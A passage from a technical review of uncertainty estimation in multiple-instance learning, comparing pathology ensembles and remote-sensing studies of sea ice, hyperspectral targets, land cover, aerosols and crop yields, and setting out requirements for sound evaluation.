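| Ensemble on one foundation model | 0.538 | 0.121 | 0.603 |
| Plain average of five foundation models | 0.533 | 0.117 | 0.542 |
| DICE without the extra penalty | 0.546 | 0.122 | 0.505 |
| Full DICE | 0.489 | 0.115 | 0.546 |

Full DICE was clearly better than the plain average on PANDA, but on the other two collections the differences between them are within the variation between training runs. Tchokponhoue and colleagues call the measure in the table calibration, but it also rewards accuracy, and full DICE was more accurate on PANDA too (F1 score 0.766, compared with 0.734 for the plain average). The table therefore doesn't show whether predictions made with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time.

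The test on a new cohort used CAMELYON16 for training and CAMELYON17 for testing. Cliff's Δ compares the entropy of right and wrong predictions. It is the share of right–wrong pairs in which the wrong prediction has higher entropy, minus the share in which it has lower entropy. DICE without the extra penalty had the best Δ, 0.66, which corresponds to an error-ranking AUROC of (1 + Δ)/2 = 0.83. The DICE variants also did best when the two datasets were swapped.

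When the same version of DICE was trained and tested within CAMELYON17, its Δ was only 0.40, an AUROC of 0.70. The change of cohort is very unlikely to have made the model safer, but it caused additional errors, which raise the AUROC if they are easy to detect, as in the ten-slide example. A hospital would also need to know how many errors remain among the slides the model accepts. The shift is also milder than a move to an unrelated hospital, because two of the five Dutch centres that supplied CAMELYON17 also supplied CAMELYON16.

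The uncertainty tests also omit the most important comparison, with the plain average of five separately trained classifiers. The other methods in those tests each used a single foundation model, so DICE's advantage could come from having five sets of features and not from training the classifiers to agree. Comparing DICE with the plain average would separate these explanations, but Tchokponhoue and colleagues did this only for classification, calibration and tumour localisation. Using the plain average instead of DICE would save little computing time, since both need all five foundation models. In the timing test, DICE took 345 seconds per slide, compared with 153 for Virchow2 alone.

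## Remote sensing: coarse labels, costly errors and thin testing

Satellite images have the same labelling problem as tissue slides. The label usually describes a whole region, but the person using the map wants to know about one spot in it. The table lists five common tasks and, for each, a decision that could go wrong if the model is confident but mistaken about a single spot.

| Task | Bag and its label | Decision at risk |
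|---|---|---|
| Sea-ice mapping | A polygon on an ice chart, with the share of each ice type | Which route a ship takes |
| Target detection | A block of pixels around an imprecise GPS position | Which ground a search team treats as clear |
| Crop-yield prediction | A county, with its reported average yield | How much food a government expects |
| Land-cover mapping | A block of pixels, with one class from an older, coarser map | Whether an agency notices that a forest is gone |
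| Aerosol measurement | The pixels around one ground instrument, with its reading | Whether a health study treats a city's air as clean |

The harms in the last column are plausible inferences from how people use such maps. For example, *Multi-Label Proportion Learning for Sea-Ice Type Prediction* (Alkaee Taleghan, Barrett and Koo, 2026) names navigation as a use of ice maps but reports no accident. The evidence below documents wrong predictions but doesn't cover what happened to people who relied on them.

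### What an ice chart leaves open

Ice analysts draw polygons around areas with similar ice conditions, mainly using radar images, which can be taken through cloud and in polar darkness. For each polygon they record the total ice cover and the shares of up to three ice types, classed by age as a stand-in for thickness. They don't record where each type is within the polygon.

Many models give the whole polygon one label. *Investigating the Effect of Spatial Context on Multi-Task Sea Ice Segmentation* (2025) describes a public dataset in which every pixel in a polygon gets the label of the ice type with a share of at least 65%, and polygons without such a type get no label. Up to 35% of the pixels in a labelled polygon can therefore have the wrong label. *IceBench* (2025), a benchmark for ice classifiers, also warns that polygon labels can miss variation inside the polygon.

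Learning from label proportions uses the shares directly. The model predicts the composition of each patch, and the loss compares the average prediction over the polygon with the chart. This label contains more information than a yes or no, but it still doesn't determine what each patch contains. For example, a ship's crew crossing a polygon that is half thick ice and half thin ice needs to know where the thick ice is. But a model fits the chart perfectly whether it predicts thick ice in the west and thin ice in the east, the reverse, or an even mix everywhere.

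Polygons with a single ice type help settle such questions, much as healthy slides do in pathology. They made up about 22% of the ice polygons in the data used by Alkaee Taleghan and colleagues.

### Evidence summed over 513 radar scenes

Those data are 513 radar scenes from the Canadian and Greenlandic Arctic, taken between 2018 and 2021. Each polygon is a bag of 800-metre-wide patches, about 3,000 on average.

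The first of two models separates ice from open water by averaging the ice probabilities of the ten patches with the most attention. It reached an AUROC of 0.961 on polygons. Its accuracy of 90.6% is less impressive, because about 91% of the polygons contain ice, so always predicting ice would be slightly more accurate. The model also misclassified 9.3% of the ice polygons as water, which would be about 90 polygons in the test set. This is probably the worse kind of mistake for a ship, although Alkaee Taleghan and colleagues describe the fraction as small. A lower threshold would detect more of the ice.

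The second model estimates the share of each ice type. For each patch, it produces non-negative evidence for seven classes, including open water. It then averages the evidence over the patches, multiplies it by 100 and turns it into a Dirichlet distribution as described earlier. An unclear patch can produce little evidence and so influence the polygon's estimate less than a clear one.

This can be a disadvantage because the chart records shares of area. Suppose one clear patch has evidence of 4 for old ice, and one unclear patch has 0.5 each for old ice and thin ice. The model estimates 88% old ice. If the unclear patch is half thin ice, the correct share is 75%, which a plain average of the two patches' probabilities would give.

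The evidential model did slightly better than its closest competitor. The table compares models that used radar alone on two measures. The error is the average difference between the predicted and charted share of an ice type, counted only in polygons that contain that type. The F1 score measures how well a model detects which types are present, and higher is better.

| Model | Error, random split | Error, separate scenes | F1, random split | F1, separate scenes |
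|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | 0.247 | 0.260 | 54.8 | 51.3 |
| Softmax variant that allows shares of zero | 0.253 | 0.265 | 54.2 | 50.0 |
| TransMIL | 0.267 | 0.273 | 47.6 | 34.6 |

The best model trained on one label per polygon had an error of 0.289 and an F1 score of only 23.9, so using the proportions helped. But an error of 0.247 is still large, because it means the estimate for an ice type was typically off by about 25 percentage points.

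Adding microwave and weather data, the location and the month lowered the error to 0.194 and raised the F1 score to 77.4. These results come from the random split, in which polygons from the same scene can be in both the training and test sets. A model given the latitude, longitude and month could partly rely on memorised ice conditions from neighbouring polygons. Alkaee Taleghan and colleagues report results on separate scenes only for models without this information, so it is unclear how much of the improvement would remain in a new area.

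The paper treats the total evidence only as a "relative confidence proxy". It says that the calibration of this evidence is "evaluated separately", but it contains no such test, and its conclusion leaves calibration to future work.

The total evidence may not track errors because, as with the evidential losses discussed earlier, training pushes it towards the same value for easy and hard polygons. The target α for each class is one plus 100 times that class's share, so with seven classes the targets always add up to 107. Any differences in total evidence would come from imperfect training. They might still track errors, but this needs a test.

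Two other results involve the model's uncertainty but don't test whether it is reliable. A variant with "bag-size calibration" makes the distribution narrower for large polygons, but this doesn't show whether confidence matches accuracy. Another variant gives polygons with little evidence less weight in training, which lowered the error from 0.222 to 0.213 when the model used all patches. This suggests that the evidence may contain some information about difficulty, but not that it is lower when the model is wrong. Sorting the 920 test polygons by total evidence would show whether the error rises as the evidence falls. This check would need no new labels, but it would test only the polygon estimates, not the patches.

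### Comparing uncertainty with disagreement between ice services

In a second sea-ice study from 2026, *Uncertainty-Aware Sea-Ice Type Mapping with Multiple Ice Charts*, Alkaee Taleghan and Barrett did test uncertainty. They collected 404 radar scenes that at least two of four ice services had charted independently, then checked whether models were less certain where the services disagreed.

Every pixel was labelled with the composition of its polygon, so the labels were as coarse as in MIL, although the models didn't pool patches as a MIL model does. The split was stricter than in most studies in this field because it always kept scenes from the same region and week together. The test set had 81 scenes.

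The services often disagreed. Where they recorded the same total ice cover, they assigned incompatible ice types to 57.7% of pixels. When Alkaee Taleghan and Barrett trained separate models on the charts of two American services, the models' thickness estimates for the same scenes also differed, by 28 cm on average. A model trained on one service's charts can learn that service's habits, and users can't detect this from the model's confidence.

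Across whole scenes, uncertainty was only weakly related to disagreement. The best rank correlation between the entropy of the predictions and the services' disagreement was 0.256. Distance to the ice edge alone had a stronger correlation with disagreement, at 0.384. The relation between uncertainty and disagreement was much stronger within 10 km of the ice edge, where one model's correlation reached 0.704, compared with 0.152 more than 50 km from the edge. Estimates of epistemic uncertainty did worse than plain entropy in most cases, and with dropout the correlation was slightly negative.

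The weak correlation may not be due entirely to the models. A network that Alkaee Taleghan and Barrett trained specifically to predict the disagreement reached a correlation of only 0.236. They conclude that the satellite data contain little information about where analysts will disagree. However, the result for distance to the ice edge suggests that at least some of the disagreement was easier to predict than the network's low correlation implies.

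Dropout was better calibrated than ensembles with the same inputs, with an expected calibration error of 0.050 compared with 0.101 to 0.141. But each pixel's label came from its whole polygon, so this test cannot detect a model that puts the thick ice on the wrong side of the polygon.

They also tried conformal prediction with a 90% coverage target. The prediction sets contained the reference label for 87.5% to 93.6% of pixels, depending on how the charts were combined for training. Coverage was 3.5 to 11.2 percentage points lower on pixels where the services disagreed than where they agreed. The sets were also too large to be much use for navigation. They averaged about four of the eight classes, while the services' charts together named an average of 1.59 per pixel.

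The most worrying error for a ship was that the models systematically underestimated the share of thick first-year ice, which is more than about 120 cm thick. It made up 15.5% of the ice in the reference charts but only 5.2% to 11.3% in the models' maps. A captain who trusted such a map would tend to expect thinner ice than the analysts had charted.

All these comparisons use charts, rather than measurements of the ice, as the reference. The services look at the same radar images, so they can agree and still be wrong. A model that confidently made the same mistakes would score well.

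### Targets smaller than a pixel

A hyperspectral camera records dozens or hundreds of wavelengths for each pixel, which can reveal a material even when it fills only part of the pixel. To learn what a target looks like, a program needs examples with known positions, but GPS errors can put the label on a neighbouring pixel, as *Multiple Instance Hybrid Estimator for Hyperspectral Target Characterization and Sub-pixel Target Detection* (2017) illustrates. MIL handles this by labelling a block of pixels positive if the target is somewhere inside it.

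Meerdink, Bocinsky and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Target Multiple Instance Learning for Hyperspectral Target Detection*, tested this on 57 cloth panels across a university campus, many of them partly hidden by trees. The pixels were one metre wide, and the smallest panels could fill at most a quarter of one. GPS positions were accurate to about 2 to 3 metres, so each bag was a block of 5 by 5 pixels around the recorded position. The block extends only 2.5 metres from its centre to each side, so an error of 3 metres could put a small panel outside its own bag, where it would count as background in the training data.

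The test measured the average share of panels found at false-alarm rates of up to 1,000 per square kilometre. For one of the new methods, this share ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 depending on the colour of the panels and the flight used for training. For brown panels, it was 0.50 when the method was trained on the first flight and tested on the second, and 0.77 when the flights were swapped. The flights covered the same panels about ten minutes apart, so performance in a new place could vary even more.

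Meerdink and colleagues tested detection accuracy but not uncertainty. Their detection score measures how closely a pixel's spectrum matches the learned one, so a score of 0.8 doesn't mean an 80% chance that a target is present. This would matter greatly if someone used a similar detector to search for mines, because the search team would need to know how likely a low-scoring pixel is to contain a mine, and they couldn't learn that from a ranking of pixels.

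### Land cover from coarse maps

Land-cover mapping has the best data for testing pixel confidence, because fine reference maps exist for some areas. Perantoni and Bruzzone (2025), in *A deep multiple instance learning approach based on coarse labels*, trained models to map land cover at 10 metres from 500-metre labels. They also made the labels coarser, until each covered 4,096 pixels, and checked the results against a 10-metre reference map.

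MIL raised average accuracy across classes only slightly, from 55.0% for a model that treated the coarse label as correct for every pixel to 56.9% for the best MIL model. The best MIL model found none of the barren land. Barren land made up about 2.6% of the fine map but only 0.05% of the coarse labels, so the model had almost no examples to learn from. An agency that used the map to look for newly bare ground would miss it.

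Perantoni and Bruzzone also used the fine maps to choose the training settings and to calculate how often each class occurs in a block, which someone with only coarse labels couldn't do. The settings had a large effect on one attention model's accuracy. When they tuned the model on a separate set with a different mix of land cover, its accuracy was 50.3%, below the 54.8% of the model without MIL.

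In *Scene-to-Patch Earth Observation*, Early, Deweese and colleagues (2022) show that a model can estimate a region's land-cover totals well but map them poorly. They trained models on the share of each land-cover class in a satellite image and tested them against pixel masks. The best model's estimates of these shares were off by only 4.7 percentage points on average. But averaged over the classes, the area that both its map and the correct map assigned to a class was only 40% of the area that either assigned to it. The model might be good enough to estimate how much farmland a region has, but using it to check whether a particular field has replaced forest would be much riskier.

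Both studies report only accuracy. Perantoni and Bruzzone had class probabilities and a correct label for each pixel, so they could have computed error-ranking AUROC and calibration error without collecting more data.

### Aerosols and crop yields

Some bag labels are numbers instead of classes. One example is aerosol optical depth, which measures how much particles in the air weaken sunlight. It changes little over tens of kilometres, so an accurate reading from one ground instrument is a good label for all the satellite pixels nearby. Those pixels differ mainly because the ground below them does. A county's crop yield is a less reliable label for individual pixels, because it is an average over fields whose yields may differ widely.

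Wang, Lan and Vucetic, in *Mixture Model for Multiple Instance Regression and Applications in Remote Sensing*, studied both cases. They assume that one "prime" pixel in each bag determines the label, but that nobody knows which. With π_j for the probability that pixel j is the prime one, f(x_j) for the prediction from that pixel and δ² for the noise, the label y has the distribution

p(y | bag) = Σ_j π_j N(y; f(x_j), δ²)

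where N is a normal distribution. This provides an uncertainty estimate at no extra cost. If two pixels have equal weights and predict 0.1 and 0.5, the average is 0.3, but the model actually considers values near 0.1 or 0.5 more likely as long as the noise is small. Wang, Lan and Vucetic used only the average and measured only its error.

They also split the bags at random. One of their aerosol datasets has 800 bags from 35 ground sites, or about 23 per site, so nearly every test bag came from a site also in the training data. The results are therefore little evidence of performance in places without a ground instrument, where people would most need the satellite estimate.

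Wang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Learning county from pixels*, used a more realistic test for crop yields. They predicted corn yields in 12 American states from 100 pixels per county, and tested each year from 2018 to 2022 with a model trained only on earlier years. The typical error was between 0.83 and 1.00 tonnes per hectare. They measured accuracy but not uncertainty. They mention an earlier model that estimated uncertainty, but it used county medians instead of separate pixels.

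Such forecasts inform prices, supply chains and policy, so the total over many counties is often what matters. If 700 equally large counties each have an independent error of about 1 tonne per hectare, the errors mostly cancel, and the average is off by only about 0.04. But if a drought makes the model overestimate every county by 0.5, the average is also off by 0.5. In August 2020 a windstorm flattened corn across Iowa, and one of the simpler models in the comparison made larger errors there that year. A useful uncertainty estimate would have to widen for many counties at once after such an event.

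The best early test of uncertainty in this area dates from 2012 and used ordinary regression, not MIL. Ristovski, Vucetic and Obradovic, in *Uncertainty Analysis of Neural-Network-Based Aerosol Retrieval*, trained 100 networks on random samples of the data to predict aerosol optical depth. The spread of the networks' predictions measured their disagreement, and a further network estimated the noise in the data. The total uncertainty was

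σ²(x) = σ²_model(x) + σ²_noise(x)

They held out each of 93 ground sites in turn, so every prediction was for a site not used in training. The correlation between a site's average uncertainty and its actual error was 0.74, a strong result for new places from a fairly simple method. At Mauna Loa in Hawaii, a high mountain site unlike most others, the networks' predictions differed and the uncertainty was rightly high.

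Mexico City was the clear failure. The other high-altitude sites all had very clean air, so the networks had learned to predict clean air at high altitude. They wrongly predicted it for Mexico City too, with low uncertainty. As with the ten lung-scan classifiers that all missed the same diseased region, the networks' agreement did not show that they were right. When Ristovski and colleagues sorted the predictions by uncertainty into groups of 1,000, accuracy generally fell as uncertainty rose. The group with the lowest uncertainty was an exception because it contained many predictions for Mexico City. A health study that relied on the most certain estimates would therefore have included these errors.

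### What a sound test needs

Test data need to come from different places than the training data. Nearby pixels have similar weather, soil and ice, so a random split overstates how well a model would work somewhere new. Keeping scenes separate reduces this problem, and in the sea-ice study it lowered TransMIL's F1 score from 47.6 to 34.6. But two scenes can show the same area a few days apart, so a stricter test holds out whole regions, with a gap between them and the training data. If the model is meant to forecast, the test data should also come from later years than the training data.

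The reference data must be finer than the training labels. For land cover, a 10-metre map can serve as the reference. For sea ice, researchers would need to measure thickness at known points within the polygons, because another chart would have the same limitation as the first. The reference must also line up with the image. If the map of a square field 100 metres wide is shifted by one 10-metre pixel, 20 pixels along the field's edges get the wrong label. A model that confidently classified those pixels correctly would be scored as confidently wrong. Researchers can reduce this problem by reporting results with and without the pixels near boundaries.

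For numbers such as yields or aerosol levels, the main check is whether a 90% interval contains the true value 90% of the time. The average width should be reported too, since very wide intervals would pass easily. Coverage should also be reported for each region or site. With 93 equally large sites, the intervals could contain the true value 93% of the time at 90 sites and never at the other three, which could easily include Mexico City, and the overall coverage would still be 90%.

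The number of independent places also limits what a test can show. The 404 scenes with several charts contain about 81 million charted pixels, but pixels in the same scene are far from independent. Researchers should calculate confidence intervals by resampling scenes or regions rather than pixels, just as they should resample slides or patients in pathology.

None of the MIL studies above combines held-out regions, a reference finer than the training labels and a test of uncertainty. Alkaee Taleghan and Barrett come closest among the recent studies with polygon labels, but they lack the finer reference.

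Coarse labels may be enough for some of the testing. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026), a general machine-learning study, estimated calibration from weak labels alone and found that the estimates could track those from complete labels. It also found that models trained on weak labels were often less well calibrated. Estimating calibration from coarse labels could make testing much cheaper where those labels contain enough information about the pixels. It wouldn't help with the polygon that is half thick ice and half thin ice, because its label is the same whichever half is thick.
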